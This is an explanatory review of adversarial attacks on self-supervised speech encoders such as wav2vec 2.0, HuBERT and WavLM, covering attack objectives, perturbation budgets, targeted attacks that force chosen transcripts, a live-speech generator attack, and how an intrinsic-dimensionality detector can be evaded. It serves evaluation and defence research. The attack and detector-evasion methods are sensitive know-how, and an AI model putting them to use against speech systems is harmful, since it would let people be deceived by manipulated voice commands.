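# Adversarial vulnerability of self-supervised speech encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT

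## How self-supervised speech encoders are trained, and how an attack on them is measured

A self-supervised speech encoder is a neural network that learns, from audio without transcripts, to turn a recording into a sequence of feature vectors, about one every 20 milliseconds. The best known are wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook AI published in 2020, and two successors from 2021, HuBERT and Microsoft's WavLM. Developers use these encoders to build systems such as speech recognizers, speaker identifiers and emotion classifiers. Such a system is adversarially vulnerable if someone can make it fail by deliberately computing small changes to the audio, which a listener may hardly notice. Since 2021, researchers have made systems built on each of the three encoders fail in this way.

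These encoders are appealing because they need very little transcribed speech. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) pretrained their largest model on 53,200 hours of audiobooks without transcripts, then trained it further on ten minutes of transcribed speech. Combined with a language model, it reached a word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong) of 4.8% on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English. Needing so little transcribed speech also concentrates risk, because it leads many systems to use the same few public encoders, whose weights anyone can download.

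### One architecture, four training objectives

The encoders have nearly the same architecture (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022, *Watch What You Pretrain For*). Seven convolutional layers slide short filters along the raw waveform and shorten it by a factor of 320, so that 16,000 samples per second become one vector, or frame, every 20 ms, each computed from 25 ms of sound. A transformer then processes the frames, and in each of its layers every frame can draw on every other frame of the utterance. The Base size has 12 transformer layers and about 95 million parameters, the Large size has 24 layers and 317 million, and HuBERT's X-Large has 48 layers and nearly a billion. Every step is differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can compute how a change in a single audio sample would change the features at the top layer.

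Pretraining hides part of the sequence and trains the network to infer it. In wav2vec 2.0, a learned vector replaces runs of ten frames at the output of the front end. The runs can overlap, so the average hidden stretch lasts 299 ms, and about 49% of all frames are hidden. The encoders differ mainly in what the network must produce for a hidden frame.

For wav2vec 2.0 the answer is a choice from a list. A quantization module rounds each front-end vector to one of at most 102,400 codewords, taking one entry from each of two codebooks of 320, and training shapes the codebooks along with everything else. For a hidden frame t, the transformer's output cₜ must resemble the true codeword qₜ more closely than it resembles 100 distractors, which training draws at random from other hidden frames of the same utterance:

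L = −log [ exp(sim(cₜ, qₜ)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(cₜ, q̃)/κ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the true codeword and the 100 distractors, and κ = 0.1 magnifies differences in similarity. A second term, with a weight of 0.1, encourages even use of the codebook entries.

HuBERT trains without distractors. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sort the frames of the training audio into 100 clusters, using a classical compact description of the sound spectrum and k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. The network then learns to predict the cluster number of each hidden frame, which is an ordinary classification problem. They then cluster the frames again, into 500 groups, using features from a middle layer of the trained network, and train a second time on the new labels. They argue that individual labels can be poor because the method relies on similar sounds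 consistently getting the same label.

*data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) trains the encoder without discrete units. It uses two copies of the network, a student that receives the masked audio and a teacher that receives all of it. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. For each masked frame, the student is trained to predict the average of the teacher's top eight layers. Those layers combine information from across the utterance, so the target includes context, whereas a wav2vec 2.0 codeword describes only 25 ms of sound.

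*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's labels but mixes some training utterances with background noise or a second speaker, over at most half their length. The model must still predict the labels of the original speech in the hidden stretches. The training data also grew from 60,000 hours of audiobooks to 94,000 hours that include podcasts, YouTube and European Parliament recordings. Training on noise does not necessarily protect the model against attack, because the added noise is random, while an attacker searches for the directions in which the network is most sensitive. The noise is also louder than most attacks. It ranges from 5 dB stronger than the speech to 20 dB weaker, while attackers mostly work at least 27 dB below the speech.

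### From encoder to working system

An encoder cannot transcribe speech on its own, so developers commonly fine-tune it into a recognizer. They add one linear layer that scores the letters of the alphabet at every frame, then train it together with the encoder on transcribed speech. Both Baevski and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues keep the encoder's convolutional front end fixed during fine-tuning, so every recognizer that follows their recipes has the same front-end weights as the public encoder.

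The new layer produces a probability for each letter in each 20 ms frame, but a transcript does not show which frame belongs to which letter. The usual solution is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss of Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, which takes every possible alignment into account. The layer may also output a blank symbol. A path is one symbol per frame, and to read it one merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With "–" for the blank, the six-frame paths "c c – a t t" and "c – a a – t" both read "cat". A double letter survives only if a blank separates its halves. The probability of a path is the product of its frame probabilities, and the probability of a transcript y is the sum over all paths π that read as y. The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, which Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in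 *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, derive step by step:

L_CTC(x, y) = −log Σ_π Πₜ p(πₜ | x, t)

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on the whole utterance x. It can be differentiated with respect to every audio sample as well as the weights, so an attacker can use gradients to change the audio, just as training uses them to change the weights.

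An encoder can also be kept frozen. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) introduced the *SUPERB* benchmark, in which all tasks share one frozen encoder and each task trains only a small model, the head, on the encoder's features. Their reason was largely practical. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which extends the benchmark to 15 tasks, reports that fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 Large takes four to eight GPUs, while training each task with a frozen encoder takes one. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) still describes current practice as end-to-end fine-tuning and the frozen SUPERB protocol.

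In SUPERB the head does not simply take the top layer. Its input is a layer fusion, a weighted average of all L layers at each frame:

z = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L, with every α ≥ 0 and all of them summing to 1

Each task learns its own layer weights together with its head, because tasks draw on different layers. Chen and colleagues note that speech recognition does well on the top layers and speaker verification on the bottom ones. The weights are a rough guide at best, because Yang and colleagues found that the layer with the largest weight does not always perform best alone. The heads are small. *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a head that averages the features over time and applies one linear layer, used for spotting keywords and for identifying speakers, intents and emotions. Speech recognition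 uses a two-layer recurrent network.

OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on transcribed audio instead of by self-supervision. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, used 680,000 hours of web audio paired with transcripts of uneven quality, and the model transcribes without any fine-tuning. Its input is a spectrogram, which gives the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands every 10 ms. Its encoder also outputs one vector per 20 ms, but a decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token depends on the audio and on the tokens before it, whereas a CTC layer's predictions don't depend on its earlier outputs. An attack on Whisper therefore raises the decoder's cross-entropy loss, its error in predicting the next token, instead of the CTC loss. Because Whisper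 and a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 differ in training data, input format and output method, a gap in robustness between them does not by itself show what self-supervision contributes.

### Counting the damage

An untargeted attack only has to cause errors. A targeted attack has to produce a transcript that the attacker chose, which is much harder. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, thought untargeted attacks less interesting because they often introduce only spelling errors. But Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, study only untargeted attacks, with transcription services and voice interfaces in cars in mind. How much harm an untargeted attack does depends on how many errors it causes, so the errors have to be counted exactly.

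The usual count is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

where S, D and I are the word substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the system's output from the correct transcript, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100%. If a system turns a three-word command into eight wrong words, that makes three substitutions and five insertions, a WER of 267%. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters.

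Both numbers depend on how the tester cleans the text beforehand. Radford and colleagues remove differences in formatting and spelling before counting errors, which cut the WER by up to half on several datasets. They warn that their cleaning rules may favour Whisper's style. WERs computed with different cleaning rules are not comparable.

Papers also define "success rate" differently. Qin and colleagues count a targeted attack as a success only if the whole sentence comes out as the attacker wanted. Olivier and colleagues define targeted success as 1 minus the WER between the output and the attacker's sentence, floored at zero, and untargeted success as the WER against the correct transcript, capped at 100%. A targeted success rate of 80% can thus mean that four sentences in five matched exactly, or that about four words in five matched on average. If success is computed from CER instead,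 an attack that achieves nothing can still score 15 to 20%, because two unrelated sentences have a CER of about 80 to 85%.

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as speaker identification, the measure is robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the system still classifies correctly under attack. When a tester runs several attacks, robust accuracy depends on how the results are combined. Suppose one attack makes the system misclassify 30 examples out of 100 and another makes it misclassify a different 30. Taking the lower of the two accuracies gives 70%, but an attacker who can try both attacks reduces accuracy to 40%. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, use the stricter method, counting an example as robust only if it survives every attack they run.

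### Computing a perturbation

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark attack on image classifiers. It starts from the clean audio, x₀ = x, and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows, for each audio sample, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's loss on the correct transcript y. The sign function keeps only the direction, and α sets the size of the step. If the step makes the perturbation larger than allowed, the projection Π returns the audio to the nearest permitted point. A targeted attack replaces y with the attacker's sentence and the plus with a minus, to lower the loss on that sentence.

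An attacker without the head has no transcript loss to raise, but can instead raise the representation drift, the distance between the encoder's features for the clean and the perturbed audio. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues run PGD on both the drift and the CTC loss to compare the two. An attack on the drift has to start from a small random perturbation, because with no perturbation the drift is at its minimum, zero, and the gradient gives no direction to follow.

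There is no standard number of PGD steps for testing speech models. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But their networks classified small images, and the result may not carry over to speech, where ten seconds of audio contains 160,000 samples and the output is a whole sentence. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues take 300 steps, and Olivier and colleagues take up to 10,000 for targeted attacks. Mousavi and colleagues stop at 50 steps with two restarts, after checking on wav2vec 2.0 that more computation no longer lowered robust accuracy. A claim of robustness against PGD is weak evidence unless it comes with a step count and a similar check.

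### How loud the perturbation is

Any system fails if the added noise is loud enough, so every result needs a limit on the perturbation δ. In speech the limit is normally a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squares of all samples. Some authors write 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²), which is the same quantity. Solved for the perturbation, the formula gives a budget: at an SNR of s decibels, ‖δ‖ = ‖x‖ · 10^(−s/20). At 30 dB that is 10^(−1.5), or 3.2% of the speech's amplitude, and since energy goes with the square of amplitude, a thousandth of its energy. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation.

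| SNR | Amplitude relative to the speech | Energy relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 10% | 1/100 |
| 27 dB | 4.5% | 1/500 |
| 30 dB | 3.2% | 1/1,000 |
| 40 dB | 1% | 1/10,000 |

Olivier and colleagues and Mousavi and colleagues report their main results at 30 dB. Nafez and colleagues set a limit of 27 dB and apply it to each sample, so no sample may change by more than 4.5% of the speech's average (root-mean-square) amplitude. A limit on the total perturbation is looser because the attacker can concentrate the perturbation in a short stretch of the recording. If an attacker puts the entire perturbation for a ten-second recording at 30 dB into one tenth of a second, its power there is a hundred times its average over the recording, and only 10 dB below the average power of the speech. A listener may well hear it if it falls in a pause.

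Human hearing is the other reason SNR does not guarantee inaudibility. A loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies (auditory masking), so the same energy can be obvious in one frequency band and inaudible in another. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) exploits this effect with the kind of hearing model used in MP3 compression. Qin and colleagues also pushed their perturbations below the masking threshold, then tested them on 80 listeners recruited online. Listeners reported background noise in 19% of clean clips and 23% of clips with masked perturbations, compared with 66% for an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner that only kept the perturbation small. When they heard a masked clip side by side with the original, listeners identified the clean one 66% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.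 The experiment used an older supervised recognizer, but the result carries over to self-supervised encoders because it concerns human hearing. For this reason, Mousavi and colleagues add an attack shaped by a hearing model to those constrained only by SNR.

In nearly all these measurements, the altered file goes straight into the model instead of being played through a loudspeaker. In simulated rooms, Qin and colleagues' masked examples never produced the target sentence. Versions optimized to survive echoes still succeeded about half the time after masking, but 83% of listeners heard noise in the masked versions.

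### What the attacker has

How vulnerable an encoder appears depends on what the attacker has access to. The most powerful attacker works in the white-box setting, with the weights of the encoder, the layer fusion and the head, and computes gradients through the full system.

An attacker may instead know only which public encoder a system uses. Wu and colleagues call this a limited-knowledge adversary. Because it does not know the task, the fusion weights or the head, it weights all the encoder's layers equally and maximizes the drift of their average.

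An attacker who lacks access even to the encoder has to compute the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and rely on transfer. A perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was computed on. Wu and colleagues call this attacker a zero-knowledge adversary, and Olivier and colleagues call the surrogate the proxy model and the target the private model.

Nafez and colleagues examine the case of a company that fine-tunes a public recognizer and keeps the result private. The attacker computes everything on the public base model and never queries the private one. This is a transfer attack, but both models started from the same weights, so the base model gives the attacker much more information about the target than an arbitrary surrogate would.

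Researchers use "black box" for several of these situations, so the term alone tells the reader little about the attacker's access. Nafez and colleagues use it for a private model that the attacker never queries, while Qin and colleagues use it for attackers who cannot see inside a model but may query it freely.

### Training a defence and testing it

The best-established defence is adversarial training, training on perturbed examples that the procedure recomputes as it goes. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimizations:

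min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training example, the inner step searches the allowed set S, usually with PGD, for the perturbation δ that maximizes the current model's loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on that perturbed example. If the loss were small for every perturbation in S, no permitted attack could succeed. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the trained model is not guaranteed to resist every permitted attack. It may also remain vulnerable to perturbations outside S, such as louder ones. The method takes a lot of computation because each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

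Testing a defence properly requires an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of how it works and restricted only by the agreed limits. The form of the attack depends on the defence. Mousavi and colleagues protect an encoder by limiting its drift and moving the head's decision boundaries away from the data, so two of their four attacks directly target drift and distance to the boundary. Nafez and colleagues give the attacker the recipe of the defence, the public base model and some other data. The attacker then trains a defended surrogate and uses it to compute perturbations.

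A test described as adaptive may still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The attack used to test a defence is therefore as important as the score, and if the defence changes, the attack has to be redesigned.

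## Testing a fine-tuned recognizer when the attacker has its weights

Many fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM recognizers are free to download, so if a company deploys one unchanged, an attacker can get its weights and mount a white-box attack. To simulate this attack, the tester chooses a quantity to maximize, limits the perturbation's loudness, and optimizes the perturbation until the damage stops growing. The tester then repeats the measurement with random noise of the same energy and reads the transcripts.

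### What the attack maximizes

The obvious choice is the CTC loss on the correct transcript, because fine-tuning minimized that same loss. The alternative is the representation drift at the top layer, which Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues compute as a mean squared error:

L(δ) = ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖² / (T · d)

Here h(x) is the top layer's output for the whole utterance, T is the number of frames, and d is the number of features per frame (768 in the Base models).

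Attacking the features can be useful even when the transcript loss is available, because the CTC loss can become large without many transcription errors. Every path that reads as the correct transcript must contain all of its letters. If the perturbation makes one letter very improbable where it belongs, the probability of the whole transcript collapses and the loss rises sharply, although the decoded sentence may have only one wrong word. An attack on the features of every frame is more likely to cause errors throughout the sentence, but it may use part of its perturbation budget on directions that the final linear layer ignores. Either objective could work better on a given model, so a careful tester runs both.

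Targeted attacks avoid the weakness, because the CTC loss on the attacker's sentence approaches zero only when the model is nearly certain of that sentence. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran the targeted attack of Carlini and Wagner, which minimizes

c · L_CTC(x + δ, y_target) + ‖δ‖²

while keeping every sample of δ below a cap. The constant c balances the two terms. Each time the attack succeeds, the procedure lowers the cap and continues, so the perturbation gets quieter. After 5,000 iterations, all three fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 recognizers in their test produced the attacker's sentence for all 100 utterances. The SNR was 35 dB for the two Base models and 32 dB for the Large one.

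An unrelated sentence shares few words with what the speaker said, so its WER against the correct transcript is close to 100%. The result is therefore a useful benchmark for untargeted attacks. If an untargeted attack on a similar model causes only a few errors at 30 dB, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than a robust model.

### Loudness and number of steps

Olivier and Raj treat an SNR of 20 dB as the level at which noise does not yet disturb comprehension, and 30 to 40 dB as imperceptible, but they warn that both figures are approximate. Testing several SNRs is better than testing one, because the curve shows where the damage from an attack starts to differ from the damage from ordinary noise.

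When the budget limits the total energy, PGD usually divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + αₜ · g / ‖g‖ )

Here g is the gradient of the chosen objective with respect to the perturbation, and Π is again the projection onto the budget. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues start with a step size of 3% of the budget and reduce it to about 1% over the first hundred steps. After the last step, they scale the perturbation up to the full budget.

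A tester can check with little extra work whether the optimization is working. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists signs that a white-box attack is failing for technical reasons: a single large step does more damage than many small ones, an attack without gradients beats the one with them, random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed, a larger perturbation budget does not increase the success rate, or an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%. A tester who sees any of these should repair the attack before drawing conclusions about the model.

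The choice of attack matters as well as the number of steps. When Nafez and colleagues tested their own defence, a PGD variant they call A-PGD raised the WER more in most settings than 1,000 steps of plain PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, or AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks. Olivier and Raj found that changing the attack reversed a ranking of models. Under PGD, recognizers built on LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture, were easier to break than transformers. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the LSTMs were harder to break. One LSTM model output the attacker's sentence in only 66% of cases, even with a much louder perturbation at 14 dB, while every transformer output it every time at 32 dB or quieter.

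### The noise control and the transcripts

Testing with random noise at the same SNR as the attack shows how much of the damage random noise alone would cause. Recognizers cope well with random noise. In *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajendran and Zou (2022) added white noise to the input of wav2vec 2.0 Base and measured how far each layer's output moved. The distance shrank from lower to higher layers, except at layer 11.

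Even so, resistance to noise is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. In *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), the recognizers that best withstood ordinary noise were mediocre against computed perturbations. The noise control needs exactly the same energy as the attack, and it should include noise that resembles speech, such as babble or a second talker, because such noise causes the most recognition errors in normal use.

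The last thing to examine is the transcripts, because WER does not distinguish an empty output from gibberish or from a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. A voice assistant may reject gibberish but act on the fluent sentence. For a targeted attack, the check is whether the output exactly matches the attacker's sentence. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) applied this check to sound that travelled through a room, playing each perturbed recording ten times through a portable speaker, recording it with a laptop's microphone and averaging the results. Unexpectedly, a heavier penalty on audible noise, which should weaken an attack, made it more successful. These attacks also needed far more iterations, which may be part of the reason.

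### What 300 steps do to WavLM and wav2vec 2.0

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues ran most of this procedure in 2026 as part of a framework they call GRIDS (Geometric Robustness via Intrinsic Dimensionality in Speech). They attacked public recognizers built on WavLM Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base, using 918 LibriSpeech test utterances of 5 to 10 seconds from 40 speakers. They ran 300 PGD steps on each objective at five SNRs. For comparison, they added three kinds of harmless noise: Gaussian noise, recorded babble, and a second LibriSpeech speaker who talks throughout. Without perturbation, both recognizers had a WER of 0.04. The table gives the average rise in WER, so 0.47 means 47 percentage points.

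| SNR | WavLM, features | WavLM, CTC | wav2vec 2.0, features | wav2vec 2.0, CTC | Gaussian | Babble | Second talker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 10 dB | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 20 dB | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 30 dB | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 40 dB | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

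The 20 dB row is the most informative. At that level, the attack on WavLM's features raises the WER by 0.47 and the attack on its CTC loss raises it by 0.20, while babble of the same energy raises it by 0.01 and a second talker by 0.10. At 0 dB, the second talker raises the WER more than any attack does, so a high WER at that level is weak evidence of adversarial vulnerability.

The table is best read as a minimum for what a white-box attacker can do, especially at the quiet end. The strongest attack in it adds only 0.14 at 30 dB, but Olivier and Raj replaced whole sentences in a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 Base recognizer at 35 dB, using a targeted loss and 5,000 iterations instead of 300.

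The wav2vec 2.0 columns may be unreliable, because two of the published tables contradict each other. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues count an attack as successful if it brings an utterance's WER to at least 0.3 and raises it by at least 0.2. For the CTC objective at 20 dB they report 78% success. If 78% of the utterances rose by 0.2 or more, the average rise must be at least 0.11, even if all the other utterances became error-free, but the listed average is 0.05. For the feature objective the average rise is 0.51, but the success rate is only 2%. Swapping the two objectives' labels on the success rates removes every conflict and makes the feature objective the stronger one on both models. The labels were therefore probably swapped, though only the raw data can confirm this.

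The Gaussian control is also flawed, because it makes Gaussian noise look more harmless at low SNR than it is. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues drew noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 for waveforms that range from −1 to 1. They scaled the noise down when it was too loud for the target SNR but never scaled it up when it was too quiet. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, the SNR is therefore 20 dB even in the rows labelled 0 dB and 10 dB, which explains why those two rows are identical.

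The table above shows the harmless-noise columns once because all fifteen values are identical to two decimals for the two recognizers. Such a match is unlikely for networks with different pretraining, so one set of numbers may have been reported for both. These controls therefore cannot show whether WavLM's pretraining on noisy mixtures made it more resistant to noise than wav2vec 2.0.

### Detecting an attack from the geometry of the features

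GRIDS was mainly an attempt to notice attacks without a transcript, by looking at how the feature vectors crowd around each other. The measure is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how fast the number of neighbours grows as one moves away from a point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the area. In a ten-dimensional space, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the volume by 1,024. Counting neighbours at two distances therefore reveals how many dimensions the data fill around that point. If F(r) is the probability that another data point lies within distance r, then

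LID = lim (r → 0) of r · F′(r) / F(r)

When F(r) grows like r to the power m, this equals m. In practice one estimates it from the distances r₁ to r_k between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −[ (1/(k−1)) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹, with the sum running from i = 1 to k−1

The LID estimate is 1.4 if all the nearer neighbours lie at half the distance of the k-th, and 9.5 if they all lie at 90% of it. A high LID means a point has very few close neighbours and many at about the same distance.

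Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to detect attacks on image classifiers. They argued that natural data lie near a low-dimensional surface in a much larger space. An attacker can change every coordinate of the input, so the perturbed point almost certainly leaves the surface. Its neighbours then come from several different surfaces, and together they fill more dimensions. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, derived a lower bound on the LID of a perturbed point and showed that it tends to grow with the size of the perturbation, so quiet attacks should be harder to detect.

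Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues computed the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of every 20 ms frame at each of the 12 transformer layers and averaged the values. For WavLM at 20 dB, the attack on the features raised the average by 6.7 and the attack on the CTC loss raised it by 3.4, compared with 0.9 for babble and 1.5 for a second talker. At 30 and 40 dB, the noisy recordings had almost the same LID as clean ones, but the attacked recordings tended to keep a raised LID in the early layers. They suggest that the distortion enters through the early layers and the deeper ones partly absorb it. They did not test this explanation directly, and it may apply only to speech encoders, since Ma and colleagues found that the gap widened in the deeper layers of image classifiers.

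LID does not measure how wrong the transcript is. At 0 dB, the second talker completely ruined WavLM's transcripts and raised LID by 4.6, while the feature attack did slightly less damage but raised LID by 16.

To turn the measure into a detector, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues averaged each utterance's LID at each of the 12 layers and trained a logistic regression on these averages to separate attacked utterances from noisy ones. They kept all versions of an utterance together in either the training or the test set. They evaluated the detector by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attacked utterance higher than a random noisy one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, depending on the model, the objective and the SNR.

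These scores overstate how well the detector would work in practice. When Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues set it to catch 95% of the CTC attacks on WavLM, it also flagged 1% of the noisy utterances at 10 dB, 20% at 20 dB and 60% at 40 dB. If one recording in a thousand is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 20% means about 200 false alarms for each attack caught. The rise at 40 dB matters somewhat less because few attacks at that level changed the transcript.

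The experimental setup also favoured the detector. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, objective and SNR, so each was tested only on the kind of attack it had been trained on. All their negative examples were noisy (Ma and colleagues had included clean ones too), so the false-alarm rate on clean speech is unknown. They also standardized the features and searched for neighbours within each condition separately, so attacked frames had other attacked frames around them. In a deployed system, one attacked recording would arrive among ordinary ones.

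Above all, nobody in the study tried to evade the detector, and LID detectors for images have done badly when someone did. Ma and colleagues, who did not offer theirs as a pure defence, attacked it by adding a penalty on high LID to the attacker's loss, but the attack never succeeded. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, it failed because the nearest neighbours change as the point moves, so a gradient computed for the current neighbours points the wrong way. A simpler attack in that paper ignored the detector and kept optimizing until the classifier was confidently wrong. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the attacked images as harmless, compared with 98% of clean images.

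Training the detector on confident attacks did not make it reliable. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained detectors on the same attack and confidence level that they later tested. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the detection rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack still fell from 89% at the lowest confidence to about 43% at medium confidence. When they computed the attack on a different network, the detectors caught between 1% and 23% of the images.

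The same test would be easy to run on speech. One would continue the attack until the recognizer scores the wrong transcript far above the alternatives, then check how often the detector still flags the input. Until someone does this, LID is useful for diagnosing what an attack does inside the encoder, but there is no good reason to rely on it as a monitor.

### An attack that works while the victim is still speaking

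PGD needs the complete recording before it can start, so it suits an attacker who can alter a file. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who wants to disrupt live speech and cannot know what the speaker will say next. They do the optimization in advance by training a small generator network, with 7.3 million parameters, that produces a perturbation in a single forward pass.

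In Xie and colleagues' Semantic Gambit method, the attacker first listens to the opening 1 to 4 seconds of the utterance, called the prefix. After a delay of 0, 0.5 or 1 second, which represents the attacker's computing time, the attacker adds a perturbation to the next three seconds of speech. The generator receives a compact description of the prefix's sound and a text combining the recognizer's transcript of the prefix with a guess at the words to come. Llama 3 8B, an open language model, produces the guess, which is at most 15 tokens long.

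The attacker needs white-box access to the recognizer only while training the generator. Xie and colleagues pass about 28,500 LibriSpeech utterances through the generator and the recognizer, and use the recognizer's gradients to adjust the generator so that the CTC loss rises. The recognizer's weights stay fixed.

The budget is a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, measured over only the three perturbed seconds. This is equivalent to 26 dB over the whole of a 12-second utterance of even loudness, which matters when comparing these results with those of GRIDS. Here the white noise did match the attack's energy, and it left the WER within 0.2 points of its clean value.

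With a one-second prefix and no delay, the attack raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 Large from 2% to 35.6%. HuBERT Large, attacked with a generator trained on it, had a WER of at most 27.2%, with a one-second prefix and a half-second delay. These corpus-level figures divide all errors by all words. Averaging the WER of each sentence instead raises the 35.6% to 49.6%, because three perturbed seconds cover most of a short sentence. The median WER was 93% in sentences of 6 to 15 words and 27% in longer ones. GRIDS averages over utterances, so its numbers are more comparable to the 49.6%.

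An attacker cannot achieve the 35.6% on live speech. Xie and colleagues measured 564 to 729 milliseconds for the whole computation on a data-centre GPU, with the language model taking 99% of that time. Only the one-second delay is long enough. The table shows the WER for each delay, averaged over the four prefix lengths. "Audio only" is the same generator without any text, and the fixed perturbation is a single signal that Xie and colleagues optimized once and added to every utterance.

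| Delay | wav2vec 2.0, full attack | wav2vec 2.0, audio only | wav2vec 2.0, fixed perturbation | HuBERT, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 27.9% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 19.0% |
| 0.5 s | 19.2% | 17.1% | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 1 s | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 18.1% |

The text nearly doubles the damage when there is no delay, but adds less than three points at a one-second delay. In practice the text compares even less favourably, because the audio-only generator needs just a few milliseconds and can work with almost no delay, where it reaches 15.6%. The language model has so far added very little to attacks on live speech, though a faster one would change that.

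It is also unclear why the text helps. When Xie and colleagues replaced the guess with the recognizer's own transcript of the coming words, the attack with no delay got weaker at every prefix length. If the advantage came from knowing what the speaker was about to say, the transcript should have helped more than the guess. The results also vary erratically between settings, and each comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

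Semantic Gambit also beat PGD, by 35.6% to 17.0% at its best setting, although PGD could see the entire recording. PGD could have produced any perturbation that the generator did, so the gap is better explained by the baseline, which ran for only 40 steps, than by the language model's guess, which Xie and colleagues credit. Trained generators are faster than direct optimization, but this result doesn't show that they do more damage.

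The generators also work, to a degree, on recognizers they were not trained on. Xie and colleagues tested perturbations from a generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 on HuBERT, and vice versa. Averaged over all twelve combinations of prefix and delay, the perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from about 2% on clean audio to 11.3%, and those made for HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's from about 2% to 8.4%.

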